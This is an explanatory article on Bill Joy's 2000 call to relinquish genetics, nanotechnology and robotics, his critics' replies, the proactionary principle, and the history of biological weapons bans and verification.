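# Relinquishing dangerous technologies: Bill Joy's proposal, its critics and the proactionary principle

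## What was the dispute over relinquishment, and who took part?

Relinquishment is the decision not to develop a technology, or not to seek the knowledge behind it, because of its dangers. The idea became widely known in the spring of 2000, when the American computer scientist Bill Joy published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired*. Joy argued that work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could end in human extinction, and that people should therefore give some of it up. Several well-known advocates of these technologies responded within months. The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real but wanted to give up only specified capabilities. The philosopher Max More called the proposal unworkable and unethical. Four years later, More wrote the proactionary principle, a rule for technology policy that puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict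 an innovation.

Joy was not the first to give such a warning. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, attributed the attention it received to Joy's standing as a leading technologist, and compared it to the stir the financier George Soros caused by criticising capitalism. The April issue of *Wired* was out by the middle of March, and The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* recommended the essay as a landmark, but expressed "considerable cynicism" about whether a robotic world was possible in a lifetime. The main participants in the dispute, by contrast, expected the technologies to arrive and disagreed about what to do.

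### The technologies and the fear of replication

Joy used "GNR" to mean genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and he included artificial intelligence in robotics. His main worry in genetics was an engineered plague, and in robotics it was a machine species that would displace humans.

Joy and his critics mostly used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build products with atomic precision using molecular machines. The word now also covers a good deal of ordinary materials science. The Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular nanotechnology, adds that the products could be of any size. Nobody could do this in 2000. The proposal depends mainly on the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that builds structures by positioning molecules. Given suitable instructions and materials, an assembler might build another assembler, which would make it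 a replicator, a machine or organism that can copy itself. Bacteria are existing examples of replicators. Joy treated the three fields together because he thought each could produce new replicators.

The engineer Eric Drexler had calculated how quickly such copying might go in the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The technical book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints the passage. Drexler estimated that a simple replicator's parts would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. A machine placing a million atoms per second would copy itself in just under 17 minutes, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions.

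Ten hours contain 36,000 seconds. One replicator working alone would make 36 copies in that time. But the copies start copying too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after *n* doublings it stands at 2ⁿ. Ten hours allow 36 doublings:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

That is about 69 billion machines, which matches Drexler's "over 68 billion". Drexler also wrote that the replicators would together weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two. The arithmetic supports these figures too. If the billion atoms are carbon, one replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. The population then passes a ton after 66 doublings, a little over 18 hours, and the mass of the Earth after 138 doublings, a little over 38 hours.

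The calculation gives only a rate of growth. Drexler imagined the replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, and remarked that the bottle would have run dry long before. How far a real replicator could spread would depend on what it could use as raw material and fuel. Popular retellings could leave out this condition. A 1987 editorial in the home-computer magazine Compute! described replicators that build their offspring from "air or mud", and warned that the process "could get out of hand".

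Drexler had also considered that possibility, in a later chapter on dangers. Artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones and able to feed on almost anything, might spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. This scenario of runaway replicators is called gray goo, though the machines need not be gray or gooey. Drexler used the name to make the point that a replicator could outcompete all life on Earth and still be less inspiring than crabgrass. Joy quoted the chapter at length in 2000 and added that a simple laboratory accident could start the process.

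### The participants

Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems in 1982 and was its chief scientist when the essay appeared. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had developed a widely used version of the Unix operating system, and at Sun he helped to design microprocessors and worked on the ideas that became the Java programming language. His hopes for technology were modest compared with those of others in the dispute. He wanted computers that were reliable and simple to use, and worthwhile solutions to real problems, one at a time. Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil came over to continue an argument about whether humans would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, whose record he respected, was presenting them as a near-term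 prospect.

Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind, described in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) a future he wanted, in which people gain near immortality by merging with their machines. He based his confidence on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological change speeds up exponentially, so that forecasts based on the current pace fall far short. But he was less carefree than Joy's essay might suggest. He said that he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies, had helped bring them to Joy's attention, and often ended up defending Joy in public debates against people who thought the scenarios technically impossible.

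Hans Moravec, a roboticist and a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics programme, went further than Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected humans and intelligent machines to join, but Moravec, in his book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, expected the machines to succeed humanity. He answered Joy in person at a Stanford symposium on 1 April 2000, in a talk included in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. He sketched thirty or forty years of development, beginning with a robot vacuum cleaner that would map a house by itself. General-purpose robots would follow, the first generation comparable to a lizard and the next to a mouse. Later generations would be able to rehearse actions in simulation and finally to reason. He discussed relinquishment only briefly, agreeing with Joy that GNR work needs no rare materials and can go on at a small scale, and concluding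 that the chance of stopping it was therefore "essentially zero".

Drexler wanted molecular nanotechnology because it promised abundance, including cheap solar power, medical repair and products that would cost no more to make than wood. He also thought society needed time to prepare, and started the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to help it do so. In February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay, the institute co-sponsored a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines for the field. Drexler attended, as did Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist whose design for controllable replicators both Kurzweil and More later cited. The institute hoped researchers would adopt their own controls before governments imposed poorly informed ones.

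More led the Extropy Institute, the most combative of the groups involved. Its members were transhumanists, people who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the movement began in 1988 with 50 copies of a magazine, *Extropy*, which More edited with his friend T.O. Morrow. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement", and extropians as those who seek to increase it. A press release of May 2000, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, listed the practical aims as longer healthy life, greater intelligence, better psychology and better social systems. Extropians saw the technologies on Joy's list as the means to nearly all of these aims.

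The two camps overlapped. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), More complained that Joy had ignored years of work on the dangers, at the Foresight Institute and elsewhere. The complaint was only partly fair. Joy had spoken at Foresight's first conference in 1989, and in his essay he discusses two of Drexler's books and mentions why Drexler founded the institute, though he calls some of Drexler's safeguards naive. The month More's criticism appeared, Foresight invited Joy to a working session on its draft guidelines. Joy took part and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, and the editors incorporated the session's comments into the next version.

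The Stanford symposium best shows how much the participants had in common. Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and Merkle all sat on the panel, as Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* records. An attendee reported in Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* that the speakers differed mainly over when intelligent machines would arrive and how dangerous self-replicating ones would be. No one on the panel held that intelligent machines were impossible. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who also spoke, conceded that this was partly due to how the panel was selected, since it included no serious doubters. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the technologies were near, but it explains why the argument turned so quickly from whether the dangers were real to whether anyone could or should hold the technologies back.

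### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*, with the doubling sum and the gray goo scenario |
| 19–21 February 1999 | The Monterey workshop drafts guidelines for molecular nanotechnology |
| April 2000 | Joy's essay appears in *Wired* |
| 7 May 2000 | More replies for the Extropy Institute |
| 23 October 2000 | Kurzweil's reply appears in the magazine *Interactive Week* |
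| 2004 | More writes the first version of the proactionary principle |

Kurzweil's article came out in October, five months after More's, but he had been defending its position since the spring. The Extropy Institute reply in May already credited him with the practical objection to a global ban and with the idea of "fine-grained relinquishment".

The proactionary principle came from a separate dispute over the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require restrictions on an activity before anyone has proved harm. Many environmental treaties already included such rules when the Extropy Institute organised an online conference, the Vital Progress Summit, for the second half of February 2004. The announcement, Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release*, listed a "crisp and concise" response to the precautionary principle among the results the organisers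 hoped for. More then wrote one, drawing on the discussions. The text was circulating by May, when Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) presented it as an answer to opponents of biotechnology and life extension. The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly's blog, notes that More revised the draft in 2005.

More did not write the principle as a reply to Joy, and the first version does not mention Joy, gray goo or relinquishment. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More takes his examples from disputes over pesticides, chlorine and genetically modified crops, which were already in use and were not plausible causes of human extinction. But More had objected in 2000 that Joy left out what people lose by going without a technology, and he made that objection into a general requirement in the principle. Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, who had been at Monterey, were also among the summit's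 keynote participants. Whether the principle can deal with the kind of danger Joy described is a separate question.

By the end of 2000, Joy, Kurzweil and More had taken three different positions. Joy held that humanity should stop developing the GNR technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing the kinds of knowledge that lead to them. Kurzweil held that whole fields such as nanotechnology must continue, but that researchers should give up specified dangerous capabilities within them, such as machines able to replicate in the natural environment. More held that open societies should develop the technologies faster and build defences against their misuse. He argued that a worldwide ban would fail and that even attempting one would prolong disease, aging and death.

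## What did Bill Joy argue?

Joy made an early version of his case in a brief talk at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on 2 October 1999. The Academy later printed the talk as Joy's *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), and *Wired* ran the expanded version. Much of the *Wired* essay is autobiography, and Joy never listed the steps of his reasoning. In order, they are roughly these:

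1. Engineered organisms, nanotechnological machines and robots can copy themselves, so one release could do damage on a vast scale.
2. Misusing them will take knowledge, without rare materials or large facilities, so individuals and small groups will be able to do it.
3. Companies are developing them for profit, in small steps that each look sensible, and nobody is in control of the whole.
4. Defensive shields would come too late, or would be as dangerous as the threat itself.
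5. Escape into space would leave most people behind, and the same problems might follow those who left.
6. More knowledge and more wealth are not worth a high risk of total destruction.

Joy concluded that the "only realistic alternative" was to limit development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge".

### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

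Joy contrasted genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, raw materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large operations. Government laboratories did most of this work for military purposes. Companies were developing GNR technologies for commercial markets, and Joy expected that knowledge alone would soon be enough to use them. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

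Joy thought a small group could do so much harm because the technologies he feared can replicate themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a single replicator can become many. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that messages could multiply out of control, but at worst they disabled a machine or network. He also cited a 1996 article by the biologist Stuart Kauffman about a peptide, a chain of just 32 amino acids, that promotes its own synthesis. Joy took this as a hint that self-replication might be more fundamental than people had thought, and harder to control.

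A simple calculation, which is not in Joy's essay, illustrates why wider access worried him. Suppose that each group able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With *N* such groups, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ

This probability rises from about 1 in 100,000 for ten governments to about 63 percent for a million small groups, even though no group has become more malicious.

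Genetics fits this description best. Joy named the plague he feared after Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a plague that kills selectively. Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects* reports that Joy told a Harvard audience in May 2000 that engineered pathogens were the most immediate threat. In a 2006 interview with Huang, *How much do we need to know?*, he pointed out that anyone could download the gene sequences of pathogens. He also mentioned a *Science* article according to which the 1918 influenza virus was too dangerous to send by courier, so a laboratory that wanted to study it should reconstruct it.

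Joy's contrast with older weapons is least clear for genetics. Germs already replicate, so biological weapons had the "amplifying factor" long before 2000. The new element would be that more people could make them.

The claim that knowledge would be enough was a guess in the case of nanotechnology, since nobody knew what facilities an assembler would need. Joy had doubted the field for most of the 1990s, after physicists persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy then thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely" within 20 years. He expected profits from molecular electronics to draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology, but he did not explain how a molecule that works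 as a switch would lead to a machine that can build things.

### Robots, dependence and momentum

Joy feared that robots could eliminate humans through economic competition, without a terrorist or a laboratory accident. He quoted a passage in which Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America. After the Panama isthmus joined North and South America, northern placental mammals with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until people could no longer afford to live. Governments could delay this by taxing the robots' output to support humans, "perhaps for a long while".

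Joy thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, because he expected computers by then to be a million times as powerful as those of 2000. That figure matches a doubling every 18 months, the rate Castillo gives in reporting the Harvard speech, which would multiply power by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, in 30 years. Joy relied on Kurzweil and Moravec for the step from computing power to intelligence. He wrote that thinking machines had always seemed very far off in his own work on software and microprocessors.

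Joy took a second scenario from a passage by the convicted bomber Theodore Kaczynski, which Kurzweil had quoted. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Society eventually becomes so complex that no human can make the decisions that keep it running, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide", even though nobody has seized power or given it away. Alternatively, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. It might then kill the rest of humanity, reduce their birth rate until they die out, or keep them comfortable but unfree. Joy saw "some merit" in the reasoning and treated the scenario as a case of unintended consequences. He compared it to the overuse of antibiotics, which had produced resistant bacteria, and the use of DDT, which had produced resistant mosquitoes.

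Joy took these worries to his friend Danny Hillis, a pioneer of parallel computing, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This did not reassure Joy, who thought a series of small advances, each sensible by itself, could add up to great power and great danger, with no obvious point at which to stop.

The Manhattan Project was Joy's main historical evidence that work on a dangerous technology can continue after the reason for it is gone. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the effort to build the atomic bomb because he feared Hitler might get one first. After Germany surrendered, some of the physicists thought the work should perhaps end, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing so that the new United Nations would know about atomic weapons from the beginning. Joy thought the project more likely continued because of momentum, since the first test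 was close. The physicists went ahead with the test despite an early worry that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. By Joy's account, a revised calculation had put that risk at three in a million. After the war, a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency failed, and an arms race followed.

Joy's comparison with the Manhattan Project supports his fear better than it supports relinquishment. One government ran the project and could have stopped it with an order. No one could stop research spread across thousands of companies that way. Joy told Markoff (2000), who reported on the essay when it came out, that he doubted anyone could rein in development in the commercial world.

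Limiting knowledge also might not prevent gradual dependence on machines. Instructions for making a plague are dangerous in themselves, and keeping them secret might prevent an attack. But in Kaczynski's scenario the harm comes from ordinary people using helpful machines, so preventing it would require restricting the use of those machines.

### The odds Joy cited

Joy relied on two other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction. He reported that the philosopher John Leslie had put the risk at 30 percent or more, and that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy wrote that these estimates were not encouraging and that they left out the many terrible outcomes short of extinction.

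Leslie's figure comes from his 1996 book *The End of the World*. The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell reviewed the book in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996) and quoted the relevant sentence, in which Leslie felt "inclined to say" that the chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Joy restated this as a risk of extinction and left out the five-century period. Leslie's figure was an overall impression. He had listed 23 sources of danger, including nuclear war, ozone loss, asteroids and an accident in a physics laboratory, and Bracewell criticised him for not combining the separate risks mathematically. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and computers were three of the 23, and biological warfare was listed separately.

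In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) described the reasoning differently. He began with a "guesstimate" of a 5 percent risk of extinction in the next 500 years, then raised it to 40 percent because of cosmologist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. Roughly one in ten of all humans who have ever lived are alive today. People living now therefore have a fairly ordinary place in human history if humanity dies out soon, but are exceptionally early if it survives for many more centuries or colonises the galaxy, perhaps one in 10,000 of all humans or far fewer. According to the argument, our position is evidence for early extinction.

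Leslie raised the risk from 5 to 40 percent, which multiplied the odds by about 13, from 1:19 to 2:3. If he had simply compared one in ten with one in 10,000, he would have multiplied the odds by 1,000 and raised the risk to 98 percent, so the 40 percent is partly a judgement too.

Leslie's 30 percent estimate gives Joy's argument only weak support. In a footnote, Joy says that the risk would be substantially higher for anyone who accepted the doomsday argument, which implies that the 30 percent did not include it. But in Leslie's article, the dangers account for only 5 percent, and the rest comes from the doomsday argument, which is not specific to GNR. Leslie also thought gray goo was probably two or three centuries away.

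Joy gave no basis for Kurzweil's estimate, only Kurzweil's caveat that he had "always been accused of being an optimist". The estimate as quoted also has no time limit.

Joy's own later estimates were about different outcomes. *Bill Joy in NYT*, Heron's summary of a 2004 magazine profile, gives Joy's probability for a "civilization changing event" as perhaps 50 percent. In 2006 Joy told Huang that he did not believe humans would become extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess". His argument in *Wired* does not depend on an exact figure, since he thought even a possibility of extinction called for great caution. But a possibility is not enough to decide which technologies to give up, because almost everything on Leslie's list is possible.

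### Shields and bans

Joy argued for relinquishment by rejecting the alternatives, and he gave most attention to defensive shields. His first example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to defend against Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought local systems might stop all but a few percent of missiles, at vast expense, but that a shield over the whole country was "nonsense". Letting a few percent through would be worse with replicators, because they could then multiply.

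Drexler had proposed an active shield of nanotechnological machines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, to destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that the shield might suffer from autoimmune problems and attack the biosphere itself. He extended the objection to genetics and robotics in a few lines, without examples, saying that they were too powerful to shield against in the time available and that the side effects of developing defences would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. The claim about side effects is hard to accept for genetics, since vaccines and diagnostic tests are defences against disease and pose no comparable danger.

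Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a counterexample. When they first appeared, people feared that they might destroy the networks they spread through, but defensive software had kept the damage below a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers. He admitted that computer viruses are not usually deadly, but argued that society would respond far more intensely to a deadly threat. This shows that defenders can keep up with one kind of replicator. It is less reassuring about extinction, which can't be repaired the way a network can after a defence fails.

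Joy later came to support defensive measures, at least in biology. By 2006 his venture-capital firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, and he told Huang that the world needed antivirals, better surveillance, rapid diagnostics and vaccines that manufacturers could produce quickly. In a talk that year, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, he called for "sensible defense" as well as limits on access, because no limit would stop every crazy person. He still thought attackers had the advantage and, according to the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, still denied that technology could solve the larger problem.

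If no limit can stop everyone, some of Joy's objections to shields also apply to bans. A ban might come too late, and in 2000 he thought the last chance to take control was approaching fast. Some people would evade it, since knowledge can be copied freely, and a single violator might be enough to cause the harm it was meant to prevent. It would also have side effects, and Joy expected the necessary inspections to take away some of people's privacy and freedom.

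But work on a shield may produce the knowledge an attacker needs, which a ban does not do. Even a ban that some people evade can also reduce the number of people capable of an attack. In the earlier calculation, going from a million groups to a thousand lowers the yearly risk from 63 percent to 0.1 percent. This assumes that the remaining groups are no more dangerous than average, but Kurzweil expected a broad ban to leave the work to terrorists and other irresponsible people. So a ban might reduce or delay the danger, but Joy had no good reason to expect the danger to disappear. By December 2003 he had a more modest aim, to "give the good guys a head start", according to Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today*.

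Joy's conclusion depends most on the claims that knowledge is enough to make a plague or an assembler and that defences will fail. If making them still took scarce equipment, governments could control the equipment and leave the knowledge alone. If defences worked well, wide access would be much less frightening. Even if both claims are true, it does not follow that relinquishment is the only option left, because Joy did not consider all the others. He never discussed building safer replicators, such as Merkle's design in which they carry no instructions of their own and must receive them from outside.

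### Humility and other goals

Joy also appealed to humility. After struggling throughout his career to make software reliable, he concluded that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. His grandmother, a nurse since before the First World War, had opposed the overuse of antibiotics out of common sense. He thought she would find it arrogant to design a "replacement species" while people still had trouble making simple things work. His argument is a good reason to distrust any promise that a replicator or a shield will behave as planned, but also to doubt his own forecasts, because engineers who cannot make software reliable may not manage to build an assembler or a superior robot.

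He also questioned what the technologies were for. Kurzweil hoped for near immortality through robotics, and Joy doubted that a person downloaded into a machine would still be human. He preferred an idea from the French author Jacques Attali, who described four successive utopias: eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity, the last founded on altruism. He adopted the Dalai Lama's view that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness.

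These appeals make relinquishment look like a smaller sacrifice by suggesting that the things people would give up matter less. That is persuasive for endless growth and perhaps for endless life, but much less so for medicine. Joy himself wrote that genetic engineering might soon provide treatments or cures for most diseases, and patients can want those without wanting to live forever.

### How much did Joy want to give up?

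Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge" but never listed them. "Limit" is also vague, since it could mean slowing research or ending it. His critics assumed he meant whole fields. In the Extropy Institute reply, Max More thought Joy wanted to give up genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology and robotics "and all associated fields". Kurzweil also thought Joy wanted to give up broad areas such as nanotechnology, but described their disagreement as one about the "granularity" of relinquishment.

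On genetics, Joy's essay does not support More's reading. He called golden rice, a crop with added vitamin A, "probably a good thing" if its developers took proper care, and said that his major concern, the plague, was narrower. He sounded more sweeping on nanotechnology. *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages* (Jackson, 2000) reported that Joy said "I won't work on nanotechnology" in a talk that May at the headquarters of the National Science Foundation. But this was a personal decision, and as a policy he suggested limiting only some research.

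Joy's premises nevertheless support broad relinquishment. If knowledge alone is enough for mass destruction, a ban that covers only finished weapons comes too late. Joy also warned that the last step to "wild self-replication" might be small and sudden, so researchers might not recognise it in time to stop. A ban would then have to begin earlier, when dangerous and useful work are often the same. In 2000, Joy did not reconcile this reasoning with his examples, which suggest a narrower policy.

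Joy's later proposals were more specific and mostly concerned biology. According to Heron, he wanted guilds of scientists to have the power to restrict access to dangerous ideas, so that nobody could simply obtain "the code to the plague or the flu". In 2006 he criticised the publication of pathogen sequences and told Huang that handling some information differently would greatly reduce the risk without hindering innovation much. In the same interview he was enthusiastic about carbon nanotubes, and his firm had put $100 million into new materials.

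He also wanted companies doing risky research to insure themselves against catastrophe, so that the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell. In a footnote to the *Wired* essay, Joy cited David Forrest, who had written on the regulation of nanotechnology. Forrest argued that no developer could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so under strict liability nobody should develop nanotechnology at all. Compulsory insurance against the same catastrophe could therefore amount to a ban on the whole field, imposed by insurers.

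## How were inspections and a scientists' oath meant to work?

In his *Wired* essay, Joy relied on inspectors and on scientists' own consciences to enforce a ban. Inspectors would verify compliance by visiting laboratories and factories and by looking for forbidden work "in cyberspace". Companies would have to let outsiders see their research, and Joy thought new forms of protection for intellectual property might make this acceptable to them. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and would blow the whistle where necessary, "even at high personal cost".

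The scheme takes up only five paragraphs of the essay. Joy did not say who would employ the inspectors, what they would look for, or what would happen to violators.

### Joy's rule for verification

Joy wrote that the difficulty of verifying relinquishment is "directly proportional" to the difficulty of telling relinquished activities from legitimate ones.

By this rule, nuclear technology was fairly easy to check in 1945. Its commercial and military uses were reasonably separate, weapons research could stay in national laboratories such as Los Alamos, and anyone who tested a bomb released radioactivity that others could measure. GNR research is far harder to check. Much of it is dual use, meaning that the same equipment and skills can serve peaceful or harmful purposes. Its commercial value makes it hard to confine to national laboratories, so the number of places to inspect grows with the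 industry. Companies also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to weapons, so inspectors can't tell from a refusal whether a company is hiding weapons work.

Joy accepted most of this. He expected verification "on an unprecedented scale" and strong resistance to it. His offer to companies would ease part of the problem, because a firm has less to fear from a leak if the law stops its competitors from using what they learn. But inspectors can recognise a forbidden pathogen or assembler design only if they understand it, so the system would spread some of the knowledge that Joy wanted to keep scarce.

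Governments failed to agree on a ban even for nuclear weapons, the easier case. Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that states hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United States put a version of this, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, but the UN never adopted it. Joy cited the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that Bernard Baruch had doomed the plan by adding conventional sanctions, but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. Joy's rule cannot explain this failure because it concerns only how well inspectors can check an agreement, and in 1946 the governments wanted different agreements.

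For genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), Joy proposed a verification system "similar to that for biological weapons". No such system existed when his essay appeared in April 2000. Governments had been negotiating one since 1995, but the talks collapsed in July 2001.

### The "shining example"

Joy took hope from the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and "without preconditions", which he called a "shining example of relinquishment".

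On 25 November 1969, after a review lasting more than six months, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce lethal biological agents and all other methods of biological warfare. It would confine its biological research to defensive measures such as immunisation (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, 1969). Leitenberg told a committee of the US Congress that the government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). This was relinquishment in a strong sense, because the United States already had the weapons and gave them up without waiting for any other country.

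Joy attributed Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons to a fear that rogue states or terrorists could easily copy them, even though creating them had taken an enormous effort. Nixon gave a different reason in public. His written statement and his spoken *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969) both argue that the weapons have "massive, unpredictable" and potentially uncontrollable consequences and might cause global epidemics. Neither text mentions terrorists or copying. Officials may have had Joy's reason in mind as well, but the public one makes the example less encouraging for his proposal. An army loses little by giving up a weapon it cannot control, far less than a company loses by giving up a profitable drug or material.

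The United States also gave up much less than Joy's policy would require, so in Kurzweil's terms this was fine-grained relinquishment. The country continued biological research, including defensive research on dangerous germs, and Nixon expected this research to bring advances in immunisation that would benefit the whole world.

The knowledge behind the weapons survived too. Leitenberg describes American defence officials as "extremely careless" for publishing technical details of biological bomblets in reports of 1962 and 1972, which the Soviet Union apparently obtained and copied. Almost every line of research in the later Soviet programme could already be seen in the American one. This supports Joy's warning that ideas cannot be withdrawn once they are known, but it also means his best example of relinquishment came too late to limit knowledge.

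### The treaty and the Soviet programme

Nixon did not ask for inspections in 1969. He said the country would not be open to surprise by an enemy that did not observe the same restraints, because American intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes.

Britain had already proposed a treaty against biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. The British draft banned research on the weapons and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final wording. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons, but it gives nobody the power to check whether states comply.

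At the end of 1971, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. By Leitenberg's account, it grew to include 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were mobilisation plants. If war with the United States seemed near, they could be ordered to start production, and within a year they could together begin producing thousands of tons of agents. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

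Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, was deputy director of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of the work. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, he put the total staff at about 70,000, with some 40,000 of them in Biopreparat. Joy's rule would lead one to expect this kind of civilian cover, since the work of a weapons laboratory can look like that of a vaccine laboratory.

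American officials had made their own renunciation harder to believe. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about biological weapons since 1965. After November 1969 they used a double agent to pass on the claim that the United States was still running a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision. Even so, without inspections a government has to rely on its rival's word that it has renounced a weapon, and here the FBI and the Army were contradicting that word.

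The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main research institutes, defected to Britain and revealed it. In March 1990 the American and British governments demanded an end to the programme, and their leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and that September Russia agreed to let visitors into its military biological facilities. Russian negotiators then stalled over how the visits would work until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

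Outsiders got into institutes run by Biopreparat and the Ministry of Agriculture because the United States and the European Union were paying to convert them to civilian work. This is the best evidence for Joy's idea of trading transparency for some benefit. The trade worked where institutes needed money, but not where the military wanted to keep its secrets.

Joy's essay does not mention the Soviet programme, although Yeltsin had admitted to it eight years earlier. The omission matters because Joy presented the 1972 treaty as the embodiment of the relinquishment he admired, yet the Soviet Union signed it and built more weapons while the United States gave up its own.

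The treaty has had some value. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists 189 states as members of the treaty on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the treaty much of the credit. But the treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of the drawbacks Nixon had pointed out, which would have discouraged many governments anyway.

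### Why inspectors can check chemistry more easily than biology

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy also cited, provides for inspections. The American negotiator Donald Mahley best explained why inspections are harder in biology, in the speech that ended the talks on biological inspections (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

Chemistry is also dual use, since the chemicals used to make nerve agents have legitimate commercial uses. But for economic reasons companies make these chemicals in a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. Governments could therefore require owners to declare every such plant, and could inspect each one regularly. Failure to declare a plant would itself be grounds for suspicion.

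None of this carries over to biology. Almost any biological facility of a reasonable size could do some weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they opened, closed and moved too often for anyone to keep an accurate list. The draft agreement would have required only some of them to submit declarations, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those.

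Some invented numbers show what this does to the odds. Suppose that a country has 10,000 relevant sites, that one of them hides a weapons programme, and that inspectors visit 100 sites a year at random. Their chance of reaching the right site at least once in ten years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or about 10 percent. If they would recognise the programme only half the time, the chance of finding it falls to about 5 percent. If they also wrongly suspect one innocent site in every hundred they visit, they will make about ten false accusations over the same period. With only 100 relevant sites, as might be the case for a class of chemical plants, the same inspectors could visit every site every year.

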